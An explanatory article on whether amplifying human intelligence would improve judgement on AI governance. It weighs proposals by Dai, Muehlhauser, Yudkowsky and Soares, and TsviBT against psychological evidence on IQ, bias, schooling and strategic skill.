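# Enhancing human judgement for AI governance: intelligence, strategic competence, self-awareness and wisdom

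## The proposal and the argument behind it

Human intelligence amplification is any method that makes people better at solving problems where progress is limited by how well they think. Proposed methods range from training and drugs to brain implants and genetic selection. Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) want to pursue it because they expect AI systems to outthink every living person. They doubt that people at their current level of intelligence can build such systems safely or agree to hold off on building them.

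Alignment and AI governance could both benefit. Alignment is the technical problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or humanity intend. AI governance covers the public and private decisions, rules and institutions that steer how people build and use AI, such as a treaty between states or a company's decision about whether to release a model.

### The IQ scale

Much of the debate measures intelligence by IQ, a score on tests of reasoning. Test makers fit the scores to a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation (SD, a measure of spread) of 15 points, so each score corresponds to a rank in the population. About two-thirds of people score within one SD of the mean, between 85 and 115. An IQ of 145 is three SDs above the mean.

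| IQ | SDs above the mean | People at or above this score |
|---|---|---|
| 115 | 1 | 1 in 6 |
| 130 | 2 | 1 in 44 |
| 145 | 3 | 1 in 740 |
| 160 | 4 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 180 | 5.3 | 1 in 21 million |
| 200 | 6.7 | 1 in 76 billion |

The last two rows are extrapolations from the curve. Too few people have an IQ of 180 for test makers to check what such a score means, and 76 billion is about nine times the number of people alive. Writers who imagine researchers with an IQ of 200 are describing an ability beyond the range anyone has measured.

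"Strong" amplification means gains of about 30 IQ points (two standard deviations) or more, enough to take a person from 115 to 145. Smaller gains can also increase the number of people with very high IQs if enough people receive them. If a whole population gained 3 points, the share above 145 would rise from 1 in 740 to about 1 in 390. A programme could therefore aim for very large gains for a few people or modest gains for many.

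### How the idea entered the debate about AI

The British cybernetician W. Ross Ashby published "Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier" in 1956. The paper is on the reading list of *Intelligence augmentation* (1994), an online notebook that already listed early education, machines, drugs and genetic changes as possible methods, with the remark that drugs "don't seem to work (yet)".

The link to AI risk came later, from people who were asking in what order humanity should develop its technologies. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2000 and since renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), at first planned to build a safe superhuman AI itself. Its members called such a system "friendly AI". Wei Dai, a computer engineer who took part in these discussions, was arguing against that plan by 2004. Dai set out an alternative in *Some Thoughts on Singularity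 Strategies*, an essay of July 2011 that appears in the index LessWrong's *Intelligence Amplification*, kept by an online forum on rationality and AI. Cloning and embryo selection, Dai reasoned, could greatly increase the number of people with the gifts of the mathematician John von Neumann, which Dai put at an IQ of 180 or more. Society could invest in those techniques and try to delay all significant AI work until the children had grown up and could take over the research. The delay is as much a part of this plan as the enhancement, since without it the children would arrive after the decisions they were meant to improve. (Dai also doubts that a high IQ brings strategic skill with it.)

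Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, took up the question in 2013 in what he described as quickly sketched thoughts. He began with the best case for amplification. Friendly AI might be so hard that only a large team of people with IQs above 200 could build it. But people with IQs between 130 and 170 might be able to build unfriendly AI by trial and error, given a few more decades and plenty of computing power. If so, amplification has to come first. Muehlhauser added that it might also make people more rational and better at philosophy, so that more of them would notice the danger and act sensibly.

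He was unconvinced on both counts. He thought researchers in the 130–170 range could probably solve the problem in 50 to 150 years if they worked on the right questions and were not racing against people building the easier, unsafe kind of AI. If they failed, he expected it would be because they lacked rationality and philosophical skill, and he was not confident that these keep rising with IQ above about 140. He had little evidence for that level. He pointed to work by the psychologist Keith Stanovich on how IQ and rationality diverge, and to clever people he knew whose views on AI struck him as badly mistaken. As evidence to the contrary, he mentioned that atheism increases with IQ past 140, but a reader objected that the study he had linked compared eminent scientists with ordinary ones and did not show a relation to IQ.

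Muehlhauser's main concern was that any powerful method of amplification would probably spread widely and speed up economic growth and science as a whole. He leaned, with some regret, towards the view that slower progress would give a better chance of friendly AI. He considered keeping the method secret, for use only by safety researchers, but judged that this would be very hard.

One reader suggested that Muehlhauser should have asked how likely a team with an average IQ of 150 is to be right when it believes it has built a friendly AI, rather than whether it could build one. The reader expected a more intelligent team to be right more often. But IQ tests do not directly measure the ability to judge whether one's own work is sound.

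### Current proposals

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, are the best-known advocates today. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that superhuman AI built with present methods would cause human extinction. They make the case for amplification in *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, on the book's website. They write that alignment is probably solvable in principle, but that today's researchers are far from able to solve it on the first critical try, while smarter humans might have a chance. Humans also start with an advantage over machines, because they share basic motivations, can usually follow one another's reasoning, and have some ability to tell kind people from callous ones. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that researchers "one or two steps beyond Einstein" could recognise their own blind spots, avoid systematic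 biases and work out a theory of intelligence good enough for alignment. They call this a "modest" improvement, though it is strong amplification by any ordinary standard.

Their second argument is about governance. Devising policies, treaties, professional rules and social norms is difficult intellectual work, and they expect smarter people to do it better. They add that if many more very smart people were speeding up medicine and science, there would be less reason to rush towards superhuman AI for its benefits.

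These routes need different people. A few dozen extraordinary researchers might be enough for a breakthrough in alignment. A treaty needs negotiators and heads of government, along with the officials and voters behind them, and most of them will not receive the enhancement. Faster science would require large numbers of people.

The most detailed programme comes from Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes as TsviBT and co-founded the Berkeley Genomics Project. The project supports work on reprogenetics, technology that lets parents make genetic choices for future children, and its members rank this work among the top few priorities for reducing existential risk from AI. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (TsviBT, 2024) surveys the options and includes a table of estimates that he repeatedly labels as made-up numbers. *SFF’s HSEE grant round; human intelligence amplification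 projects I’d like to see* (TsviBT, 2026) also lists wisdom, strategic ability, philosophical problem solving and deep empathy among his aims. For most practical purposes, however, his main goal is to increase IQ, because it is much easier to measure than the other qualities "and therefore much easier to increase".

He also counts a method as genuine amplification only if it increases a person's ability to solve hard problems. Keeping people awake for longer, lifting their mood or improving their scores on exercises that do not carry over to hard problems would not qualify. In a separate *FAQ* on methods with small effects, TsviBT writes that a key challenge is finding good reason to think a method raises general intelligence at all, and that anyone who has found such a reason can probably make the method strong.

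Work of this kind has begun to attract funding on a small scale. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants on behalf of the investor Jaan Tallinn and other funders, opened a round for "human self-enhancement and empowerment". The round covered technical research on enhancement and philosophical research on how people should use it. The fund expected to distribute $2 million to $4 million, about a tenth of the $20 million to $40 million it planned for all its rounds that year. TsviBT was one of the advisers evaluating the applications, which closed on 8 July 2026. The organisers expected to announce recommendations by the end of November.

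The fund's reasons differ from those of Yudkowsky and Soares. Its organisers fear that AI could replace the human species, and they present enhancement as a way for humans to "keep pace with AI, both economically and ecologically". This is a far more demanding target than solving alignment, because human ability would have to keep rising for as long as AI's does, whereas solving alignment is one difficult job that enhanced people would have to finish before it is too late.

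### The argument in five premises

Advocates seldom set the argument out in steps. Put in order, it has five premises:

1. The quality of human judgement limits how well people handle AI.
2. Within that judgement, one particular capacity is what is scarce.
3. People can raise that capacity.
4. Raising it lowers the risk from AI on balance.
5. People can raise it in time.

TsviBT (2025) states the first premise plainly in *HIA and X-risk part 1*: "We're still bottlenecked on ideas". He argues that nobody knows how to align a superhuman AI, halt progress towards one by other means, or persuade nearly everyone to refrain from building one for a century. Someone could reject this premise by arguing that the shortage is of something other than ideas. For example, the head of an AI company may fully understand the danger and carry on because a rival would otherwise build superhuman AI first. In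 that case, better thinking helps only if it produces a way out of the race.

The second premise requires choosing what to enhance, and there are four main candidates. General intelligence is the ability that IQ tests are designed to measure. Strategic competence is skill at choosing goals, problems and courses of action at the highest level, when other agents respond and feedback is scarce. Self-awareness is accurate knowledge of the limits, errors and motives of one's own thinking. Wisdom is good judgement about what matters and how to act on it, including humility and regard for other perspectives, though definitions differ.

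Suppose a minister has to decide whether to sign a treaty pausing the training of large AI models. General intelligence helps the minister follow the technical evidence. Strategic competence helps the minister foresee how rival governments and companies will respond, and ask whether a pause is the right goal. A minister with little self-awareness may miss that the whole case rests on one trusted adviser, or that an approaching election is making one answer look better than it is. Wisdom helps the minister judge how much weight to give people who would be worse off under the treaty and have no say in the decision. A failure in any of these capacities could produce a bad decision, and improving one might not improve the others.

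The third premise requires a method that works and a measure that can show it works. The fourth is about the net effect, since people who think better can also build dangerous AI faster. TsviBT has written about both sides of this objection.

The fifth premise compares the time available with the time a method needs. A child born after embryo selection would need more than twenty years to become a working researcher. In an *FAQ* on whether advanced AI will come too soon for reprogenetics, TsviBT replies that nobody should be very confident that such AI will arrive within a decade or two. He adds that visible progress on amplification might weaken the motive to build advanced AI, and that no other strong method is obviously faster.

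The argument needs all five premises, so moderate doubts about each one compound. Someone who gave each premise a 70% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it, would give the whole argument about a 17% chance. That could still justify some spending, because the stakes are high and few people work on the problem. TsviBT relies partly on this point, calling amplification "super neglected" and contrasting work on it with becoming the 3,000th person to work on AI safety.

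The other premises all depend on which capacity the second identifies as scarce. If it is IQ, tests already exist and genetic methods have a target, but those methods take a generation, and high IQ is also useful to people building dangerous systems. Calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often one is right, is one part of self-awareness. An instructor could try to teach it to serving officials within months, so timing would be much less of an obstacle, but calibration may not be what those officials most lack. Wisdom looks the least likely of the four to do harm, since its definition includes good judgement about what matters, but as long as researchers define it differently, they will also disagree about whether a course or a drug has increased it.

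TsviBT's answer would make the choice less important. He argues that judgement and wisdom are "difficult cognitive tasks" and that even good values depend on understanding, so more brainpower should improve them as well. If he is right, raising IQ also improves at least some of the other traits, and advocates can reasonably aim at what they know how to measure. Muehlhauser's doubt about IQs above 140 directly challenges this argument. If rationality and philosophical skill stop rising at that level, a programme could produce thousands of people with exceptional scores without making the scarce capacity much more common.

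## General intelligence and its limits as a target

A typical IQ test asks people to complete visual patterns, explain words, repeat strings of digits backwards and match symbols against the clock. People who do well on one of these tasks tend to do well on the others, even when the tasks look unrelated. Psychologists call the ability that seems to explain this general intelligence, and many place it at the top of a hierarchy, above broad abilities such as memory and verbal skill. *Students’ intelligence test results after six and sixteen months of irregular schooling* quotes the psychologist Linda Gottfredson's definition, which includes reasoning, planning, abstract thought and learning from experience, but not mere "book learning" or skill at taking tests.

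IQ scores predict school results particularly well, and job performance and income less closely. Researchers express the strength of such a relation as a correlation, where 0 means that knowing one quantity doesn't help predict the other and 1 means that it predicts the other perfectly.

Whoever writes an IQ test chooses the questions and makes sure that each has a known answer. A minister deciding whether to sign an AI treaty may be working on the wrong question, and may never find out whether the decision was right. High intelligence probably helps with this sort of problem too, but a test score does not show by how much.

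IQ is the default target largely because it is convenient. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, an essay on how human intelligence amplification (HIA) might do harm, TsviBT counts political charisma, good judgement, philosophical ability and empathy as parts of intelligence, but not kindness or determination. In practice he still aims at IQ because it is easier to measure.

To select genetically for a trait, researchers first have to measure it in a very large number of people and compare their DNA. They have reasoning scores for many people, but nobody has given a comparable number of people an accepted test of wisdom. A commenter on the essay imagined a wisdom quotient, or "WQ", and thought gathering enough data to build a method on it would take far too long. TsviBT concedes that raising only the traits people can easily measure might have distorting effects.

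### Wei Dai's inference

Dai, the computer engineer who proposed delaying AI until enhanced children could grow up, has since become more doubtful about enhancement, and explains why in a comment on *HIA and X-risk part 2*. If Dai has an IQ of 145, about 11 million people have a higher one, and almost all of them, including the mathematician Terence Tao, are doing nothing about the risk from AI. Ten years ago, the explanation could have been that they had never thought about AI, but Dai thinks this is out of date and concludes that strategic competence is "surprisingly little correlated with, or not much scaled by, intelligence". If so, amplifying intelligence would do little about what Dai regards as humanity's main shortage, and it could create new strategic problems for people who already fail to solve the existing ones.

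The figure of 11 million is too high. It assumes a mean IQ of 100 for the whole world, but test makers set that mean using people in rich, healthy countries. When TsviBT objected, Dai had AI models redo the estimate. Assuming a world mean of 90 gave 1 million people. Using separate assumptions for different regions gave 7.5 million, 6.1 million of them in East Asia, and slightly lower averages for China reduced the total to 6 or 7 million. The correction barely weakens the argument, since even 1 million is hundreds of times the few thousand people who work on AI safety.

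The step from "almost none of them work on AI risk" to "almost none of them are strategically competent" is much harder to justify. Many of these people may think the risk is small. Someone who believes that and works on cancer instead is acting sensibly given that belief, even if they are wrong about AI. The inference is therefore most convincing to readers who already believe that the danger is large and that any competent strategist would see it.

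Interest and incentives also affect what gifted people work on. TsviBT's essay describes how money and status draw them into building AI, and how little alignment research offers them by comparison. Alignment research has fewer well-defined problems, and most experiments reveal little about systems that do not exist yet. A brilliant mathematician could therefore accept the warnings about AI and still see no way to contribute.

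Dai was once in roughly this position. In the essay *Trying to understand my own cognitive edge*, Dai recalls worrying about an AI takeover as a first-year student, after reading a novel by Vernor Vinge. Dai decided that smarter and harder-working people would take care of AI safety, skipped the AI courses and went into cryptography to help from the edge of the field. An observer who counted only the people working directly on AI safety would have assumed that Dai had failed to see the problem.

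Even people who see the danger and want to act may be unable to do much alone. A commenter on another of Dai's essays, *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach*, argues that plenty of people are strategically competent in the sense that they realise building superintelligence now is a bad idea, but that they lack the power to coordinate the world.

If strategic competence follows a bell curve, as IQ scores do, a low correlation with IQ cannot explain the shortage of people working on AI risk. About 11 million people in the world, or 1 in 740, would be at least three standard deviations above the mean in strategic competence, whatever the correlation. The correlation only affects which people these are. If that level of skill were enough to make someone work on AI risk, millions of people would be doing so, most of them with IQs below 145. Either the necessary skill is much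 rarer than 1 in 740, or something other than skill is keeping people away.

Dai gives better evidence in a footnote to the comment, noting how long it took for anyone to write down "very obvious" strategic arguments about AI. Salaries and a lack of research problems explain less of this delay, because writing down an argument does not require a new career. But an argument can look obvious once somebody has made it, and Dai, who calls these arguments obvious, is one of the few who made such arguments early.

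*Trying to understand my own cognitive edge* also suggests what may matter besides a high IQ. Dai's score on the SAT, the American university admissions test, corresponded to an IQ of about 135, though Dai suspects the true figure is closer to 146, the 99.9th percentile. Cryptography seemed to be full of much cleverer people. Yet Dai published one of the first designs for a digital currency in 1998, before Bitcoin, and was arguing for a pause in AI development by 2004. Dai tentatively attributes this to a combination of good reasoning, financial independence and a habit of looking for flaws in one's own ideas. Cryptographers acquire that habit because colleagues quickly expose their mistakes.

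On this account, overconfidence and pressure from employers can delay important ideas by years or decades, and a considerable IQ advantage does not make up for them. Dai concludes that genetic enhancement may not be enough without separate efforts to reduce these distortions. This is one person's explanation of their own success, and Dai does not rule out luck. TsviBT replied that he does not "update very much on anecdotes" about people's supposed IQs and talents.

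### What a correlation would and would not show

In his main reply, TsviBT accepts part of Dai's point. He classes strategic competence with philosophical problem solving, deep empathy, wisdom and the ability to organise large groups. He suggests that each of these needs high intelligence together with other traits that nobody has yet identified. More IQ still helps people who have those traits a lot, and it can partly substitute for the traits in people who lack them, but only "at a fairly poor rate" and with the help of good ideas from the surrounding culture. For example, someone without a gift for empathy might learn to understand other people by being very clever and working very hard at it.

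A reply under Dai's essay on cognitive edge makes a similar case with an invented example of two therapists who do equally well. One has an IQ of 130 and a great gift for following a client's state of mind. The other has an IQ of 155 and less of that gift, but thinks of more explanations, revises them faster and communicates more clearly. The reply adds that if many more people had very high IQs, more people would combine them with high levels of the other important traits.

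If IQ and strategic skill have a correlation of 0.3 and both follow bell curves, about 1.4% of people with an IQ of 145, three standard deviations above the mean, are at least as exceptional in strategic skill. People with that IQ are on average 0.9 standard deviations (0.3 × 3) above the mean in strategic skill, and they vary around that average with a standard deviation of about 0.95 (the square root of 1 − 0.3²). The threshold of 3 is therefore about 2.2 of these smaller standard deviations above their average.

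| Correlation between IQ and strategic skill | Average strategic skill at IQ 145 | Share at IQ 145 who are 3 SDs up in strategic skill |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At the population mean | 0.135% (1 in 740) |
| 0.3 | 0.9 SDs above it | 1.4% (1 in 72) |
| 0.6 | 1.8 SDs above it | 6.7% (1 in 15) |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth, because there is no accepted test of strategic competence at the highest level. If the correlation is 0.3, though, Dai and TsviBT can both be right. More than 98% of people with an IQ of 145 would not be exceptional strategists, so Dai should expect to be disappointed by nearly all of them. But about 14,000 in a million of them would be exceptional strategists, about ten times the 1,350 in a million among people chosen at random.

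The calculation describes people who reached an IQ of 145 naturally. Raising someone's IQ to 145 might not give them the same chance of being a great strategist. Suppose some feature of a good upbringing improves both reasoning and strategic skill, but neither affects the other. A drug that raised an adult's IQ from 115 to 145 would then not change their strategic skill. With a correlation of 0.3, about 0.23% of people with an IQ of 115 are exceptional strategists, and taking the drug would not change that figure.

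If better reasoning directly improves strategy, some of the benefit will carry over. For embryo selection, how much carries over depends on how far the same genetic variants affect both traits. The calculation also assumes that the relation between the traits is the same at every level of IQ, which Muehlhauser doubted for scores above about 140.

*HIA and X-risk part 2* lists several qualities that alignment research needs, including patience, humility and a "security mindset", the habit of asking how a system could fail. TsviBT thinks these are less closely related to IQ than technical problem solving is. If these qualities multiply the value of intelligence, a large gain in IQ does little for a researcher who has almost none of them. The reply with the two therapists concludes from this that better measures of personality traits currently deserve a higher priority than better measures of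 IQ, even though the biotechnology is still the hardest part of any genetic programme.

### Intelligence and biased reasoning

Psychologists have direct evidence about how intelligence relates to one component of good judgement, avoiding systematic errors in reasoning. Muehlhauser cited Stanovich's work when he questioned the value of very high IQs, but it gives him only partial support. In *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, Stanovich and Maggie Toplak write that almost every cognitive bias in their early studies was related to intelligence, with higher scorers generally less prone to error. One example is framing, where many people choose differently when the same outcomes are described as losses instead of gains. *Differences in decisions affected by cognitive biases* reviews a study by Toplak and colleagues in which verbal and non-verbal intelligence were the only significant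 predictors of resistance to this effect.

Myside bias, the tendency to favour evidence and arguments for what one already believes, does not fit this pattern. In one type of experiment, people write down arguments on both sides of a controversial issue, and they usually produce more for their own side. Stanovich, Toplak and Richard West found that the size of this imbalance was almost unrelated to intelligence. It was also unrelated to dogmatism, enjoyment of thinking, and scores on a questionnaire about open-mindedness.

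*Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* reports a similar result from two studies of how people judge true and false claims. Myside bias explained a considerable part of the variation in which false claims people accepted, but none of 15 measures of individual differences reliably predicted who had more of it. These included cognitive reflection, a test of whether people stop to check an answer that comes easily to mind.

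This is an awkward exception for AI governance, where many of the important judgements are about one's own side. The head of an AI company has to decide whether the company's own model is safe, and a government has to assess a rival's offer of a treaty. If intelligence gives little protection against myside bias, a cleverer executive may understand the safety report better and still read it too favourably. (People also notice bias in others more readily than in themselves, which makes the problem harder to correct.)

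Stanovich, West and Toplak have tried to measure these skills directly with the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking, a test they present in their 2016 book *The Rationality Quotient*. Makay (2019), in *Book Review*, notes that psychologists had previously had little success in building such a test, despite decades of research on biases and two Nobel prizes.

A well-known experiment suggested that better reasoning can even make people more biased. Dan Kahan and colleagues asked Americans to interpret a small table of results from a study, which was about a skin cream for some people and gun control for others.

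*Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* gives an invented example of policy data. Among cities with gun control, crime rose in 223 and fell in 75. Among cities without it, crime rose in 107 and fell in 21. A hasty reader compares 223 with 107 and concludes that gun control goes with rising crime. But crime rose in a smaller share of the cities with gun control (75%) than of those without it (84%).

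Kahan's team randomly varied which answer was correct. People who were good with numbers did better than others when the table was about skin cream, and also when the correct answer about gun control suited their politics. When the correct answer went against their politics, their advantage disappeared. The most numerate people were therefore the most polarised, as if they were using their skill to defend their side. The researchers called this "motivated numeracy". If it were a general feature of human reasoning, raising everyone's intelligence could deepen political conflict over AI.

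Later experiments have mostly failed to find the effect. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) lists one independent team that reproduced it, six papers that did not and three with mixed results. Kahan's group had suggested that small, unrepresentative samples might explain the failures. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore tested 2,355 people, about twice as many as the original study, from a nationally representative panel that they had checked with one of the original researchers was suitable. They used gun control and four other divisive topics, including immigration and taxation.

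People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their politics, but numeracy helped by almost exactly the same amount whether or not the answer suited them. On gun control, the subject of Kahan's original study, the pattern tended in the opposite direction to his. Political loyalty made a clear difference to people with below-average numeracy and no significant difference to the rest. Only taxation showed a pattern like Kahan's, and it was not statistically significant.

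The fear that intelligence makes political bias worse therefore has little support. Across the five topics, though, numeracy did not reduce the bias either. More numerate people got more answers right, but political loyalty reduced their accuracy about as much as it reduced everyone else's. These results may not apply to IQ, which is broader than numeracy, or to judgements about AI risk, where the evidence is far more complex than a table with one correct answer. *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy* describes a separate experiment in which numerate people were better at telling two fictitious studies apart. The results did not settle whether numeracy changed how much people's existing attitudes influenced them.

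### Intelligence and influence

To have influence, someone who reasons well must also persuade other people or hold a position that makes persuasion unnecessary. *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, observes that "The physicists are not running the world." It argues that power comes mostly from the authority and trust needed to get large numbers of people to work together. Games such as Go are misleading examples because their rules remove nearly everything except reasoning.

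Intelligence matters more when people compete for money, but it is still only part of what counts. *Strategic Intelligence* reports experiments in which participants competed for cash in a market. Both the ability to solve abstract problems and a separately measured ability to anticipate competitors raised their profits.

TsviBT also concedes that persuading the public and policymakers to restrict AI may depend less on difficult new ideas than on slowly explaining the danger and giving people time to absorb it. Intelligence amplification would do little to speed this up, since most of these people will not receive much of it.

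### Raising IQ through schooling and training

Schooling is the best-supported way to raise IQ without intervening in biology. Comparing graduates with people who left school early would prove little, since children with higher IQs tend to stay in education longer. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, combined studies that try to get around this problem. They had 142 estimates from 42 data sets covering more than 600,000 people. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* gives their averages for three types of study:

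| Comparison | Gain per extra year of education |
|---|---|
| Children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school | 5.23 IQ points |
| People before and after a law lengthened compulsory schooling | 2.06 IQ points |
| People with similar earlier scores who went on to more or less education | 1.20 IQ points |

A Norwegian reform is an example of the middle comparison. Between 1955 and 1972 the government raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, and different areas made the change at different times. Researchers could therefore compare young men schooled under the old and new rules, using the tests they all took on entering military service at 19. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* reports a gain of 3.7 points for each extra year of schooling, based on data from more than 100,000 men.

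Genetic data give a similar figure. *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer’s disease* uses inherited differences related to education as a kind of natural experiment, and its estimate works out at about 2.4 points a year.

Ritchie and Tucker-Drob call schooling the "most consistent, robust, and durable method" yet found for raising intelligence. Sparks (2018), in *Yes, School Does Permanently Boost IQ, Study Finds*, reports that the gains last into old age.

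The figure for higher education is the least reliable. *A formal model* argues that the studies behind it have a serious weakness, and that the true effect could be zero. IQ tests contain some error, so two people with the same score at 18 may differ in ability. The one who goes to university is more likely to be the one whose score understated their ability. That person will tend to do better on a later test even if university has taught them nothing that the test measures. This matters for AI governance because most officials and researchers have already finished school, so the evidence on higher education is the most relevant to anything one could offer them.

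Schooling also falls well short of strong amplification. At 2 IQ points a year, a gain of 30 points would take 15 extra years, even if the later years helped as much as the early ones. If everyone in a population gained 2 points, the share with IQs above 145 would rise by about half. But compulsory schooling laws mainly affect people who would otherwise have left early, so their effects provide little evidence about what extra teaching does for the most able.

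It is also unclear how much of the gain is in general ability. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* notes that schools mainly teach specific knowledge and skills. Some of these, including better test-taking strategies, may also raise scores on reasoning tasks.

Brain training has the same weakness in a more severe form. In a typical programme, people spend several weeks practising a memory task, such as recalling whether the current item in a sequence matches one shown a few steps earlier. They get much better at that task and somewhat better at similar ones. But trials that compare the training with another engaging activity generally find little or no lasting gain on reasoning tests that participants have not practised. Psychologists had hoped for this broader improvement in reasoning, which they call far transfer. There is also no good evidence that the training improves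 complex decisions in ordinary life.

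## Strategic competence: what it is and why it is hard to measure

Strategic competence concerns choices at the highest level, including which problems to work on. Teachers and brain-training programmes give people problems that somebody else has already chosen.

Dai calls strategy at that level "grand strategy" and separates it from operational strategy, which serves a concrete task. If an AI company has already decided to release a new model by March, it needs operational strategy to hire engineers, secure chips and time the launch to beat a rival. Deciding whether to race at all takes grand strategy. Dai expects grand strategy to get less attention, since AI companies already have good reason to build systems that handle concrete tasks well. A donor with $1 billion to spend on reducing AI risk might ask an adviser how to set up a research institute, but Dai would first ask which questions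 a donor should be asking.

### Cleverness, influence and luck

Dai's career suggests that strategic competence can be separate from cleverness. In *Trying to understand my own cognitive edge*, Dai recalls struggling for three months to learn an advanced method of factoring large numbers, then meeting another intern who had mastered it in the same time and was already presenting an improvement. Dai credits later successes, such as an early design for a digital currency, to a sense of which problems were important and promising. Others had done little work on these problems, so high but not world-class intelligence was enough to make progress.

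Readers ignored some of this work for ten or twenty years, and Dai accepts that "my style is terrible" for gaining influence. Persuasion is a separate skill, and someone can be very good at it while backing a bad plan. A head of government can impose a poor strategy, while an official with a better one may never be heard.

Luck is harder to separate from skill. Shortly before share prices crashed in the Covid-19 pandemic, Dai put a tenth of their wealth into options that would pay out if the American stock market fell, and the bet doubled that wealth. When a commenter suggested that the world seldom rewards such a philosophical way of thinking, Dai replied that the results "speak for themselves". The results are impressive, but the gain on this bet came from a single event. An investor who made the same bet a year earlier, for equally good reasons, could have lost the money.

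### The parts of the skill

Strategic competence has at least four parts: choosing the problem, anticipating other agents, managing systems whose effects arrive late, and knowing when to stop or change course. Dai's case against MIRI's early plan to build a safe superhuman AI involved several of these, including anticipating other agents and knowing when to change course. Dai agreed with Yudkowsky that the task was difficult and that other developers would not try hard enough to make their systems safe. But Dai found it implausible that a small team could win a race against the rest of the world's developers, who were spending less effort on safety.

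Researchers know much more about some parts of strategic competence than others. Economists study anticipation with games, and psychologists study delayed effects with computer simulations. Neither method reveals much about how people choose which problem to work on, because the experimenter chooses it for them.

### Guessing what other people will guess

A standard way to measure anticipation is the guessing game that Nagel (1995) studied in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*. Everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins.

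People who pick at random will average about 50. A player who expects everyone else to do this should pick two-thirds of 50, which is about 33. A player who expects everyone else to work that out should pick about 22, and so on.

| Steps of reasoning | What the player expects others to pick | What the player picks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No expectation | Any number (50 on average) |
| 1 | 50 | 33 |
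| 2 | 33 | 22 |
| 3 | 22 | 15 |
| 4 | 15 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0 |

If everyone picks 0, nobody can do better by switching. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium. But 0 is a good choice only if the other players reason the same way, and most people don't. The Danish newspaper *Politiken* ran the game in 2005 with 19,196 players, and the average was about 33, which made the target about 22. A player who stopped after two steps of reasoning would have been very close to winning, while one who reasoned all the way to 0 would have done worse than everyone who picked a number between 1 and 43.

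To win, a player has to know how far the other players will reason, which depends on who they are and cannot be deduced from the rules of the game. A government can likewise go wrong by treating its rivals as perfect calculators. It might refuse to propose a pause in AI training because a perfectly calculating rival would cheat, when the actual rival would have kept to the deal.

Gill and Prowse (2016), in *Cognitive Ability, Character Skills, and Learning to Play Equilibrium*, tested whether intelligence helps in a guessing game. They gave 780 students a reasoning test with visual patterns and divided them into an upper and lower half by score. Groups of three then played ten rounds, and the player whose guess was closest to 70% of the average won $6 each round. Players knew which half their opponents came from and saw everyone's guesses after each round.

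In the first round the upper half picked 42.9 on average and the lower half 43.6, a difference that chance could easily explain. The upper half pulled ahead with practice and, over ten rounds in mixed groups, earned $3.56 more than the lower half, in a game where the average player earned $20. They also reasoned further ahead against opponents with high scores, whereas the lower half did not adjust to their opponents. Agreeable and emotionally stable people did better too, but the effect of test scores was about 75% larger.

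In this experiment, then, intelligence mainly helped people learn from quick and complete feedback. A minister negotiating an AI treaty may get only one round. (Gill and Prowse cite other experiments in which more intelligent players picked lower numbers in a single round, but a lower number is not always a better choice.)

Gill, Knepper and colleagues (2024) later compared intelligence with judgement in *How Cognitive Skills Affect Strategic Behavior*. They had 141 students play a similar game, then take a reasoning test and a test about how to handle awkward situations at work. Scores on the two tests correlated at only 0.34. Students with better reasoning scores picked 0 more often, while those with better judgement picked it less often and were slower to switch to it as their group's average fell. This restraint may be a skill, because picking 0 is often unprofitable while other players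 are still lowering their numbers. However, once the researchers took reasoning scores into account, good judgement did not clearly predict how many steps ahead people reasoned.

For the market experiments in *Strategic Intelligence*, Sheen Levine, Mark Bernard and Rosemarie Nagel designed a market in which, according to economic theory, nobody should make an unusual profit, because the products were identical, everyone had the same information and technology, and anyone could enter. Some participants still made much more money than others. Skill at solving abstract problems and skill at anticipating competitors both raised profits, but the two were uncorrelated. If the same were true of ministers and executives, people chosen for very high IQs would be no better than average at anticipating rivals.

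Among professionals, anticipation may even matter more than intelligence. Angrisani, Cipriani and Guarino (2023), in *Strategic Sophistication and Trading Profits*, recruited traders and portfolio managers in London to trade an invented asset and then play the guessing game. How many steps ahead they reasoned in the guessing game was the only significant predictor of their trading profits; their scores on tests of cognitive ability did not predict profits. Compared with those who appeared to pick at random, those who reasoned one to three steps ahead earned 17% more, and those who reasoned further earned 31% more, even though reasoning that far can lose the guessing game.

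Among students it was the other way round, with cognitive ability predicting profits and the guessing game playing a minor role. Angrisani and colleagues suggest that traders differ from students because they have chosen their profession and have experience of real markets. Senior officials have also come through a long selection process, so the remaining differences in IQ among them may be a poor guide to which are good strategists.

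### Running a simulated town

The guessing game has simple rules and immediate results. To study decisions with tangled and delayed effects, the German psychologist Dietrich Dörner and his colleagues put people in charge of simulated towns, factories and countries. Dörner observed that people who write to newspapers about complex political problems usually think they could do much better if they were allowed to try, and the simulations let participants try.

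Their best-known simulation is of a small town called Lohhausen. Participants served as mayor for ten simulated years, or about ten hours of real time. The town had more than 2,000 variables, many of them connected, so a decision in one area could cause trouble in another. According to *Complex Problem Solving* (Dörner and Funke, 2017), the ability to stay calm and the ability to switch easily between detailed analysis and a view of the whole situation predicted who would be a good mayor, but IQ scores did not.

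Dörner and Funke list typical mistakes in such simulations. People react directly to the latest figures, look for information selectively, fail to test their theories and wander from one subject to another. When the complexity overwhelms them, they think less about what they are doing, act faster, take more risks and cling to their existing explanations. This makes it especially hard to change course when it matters most.

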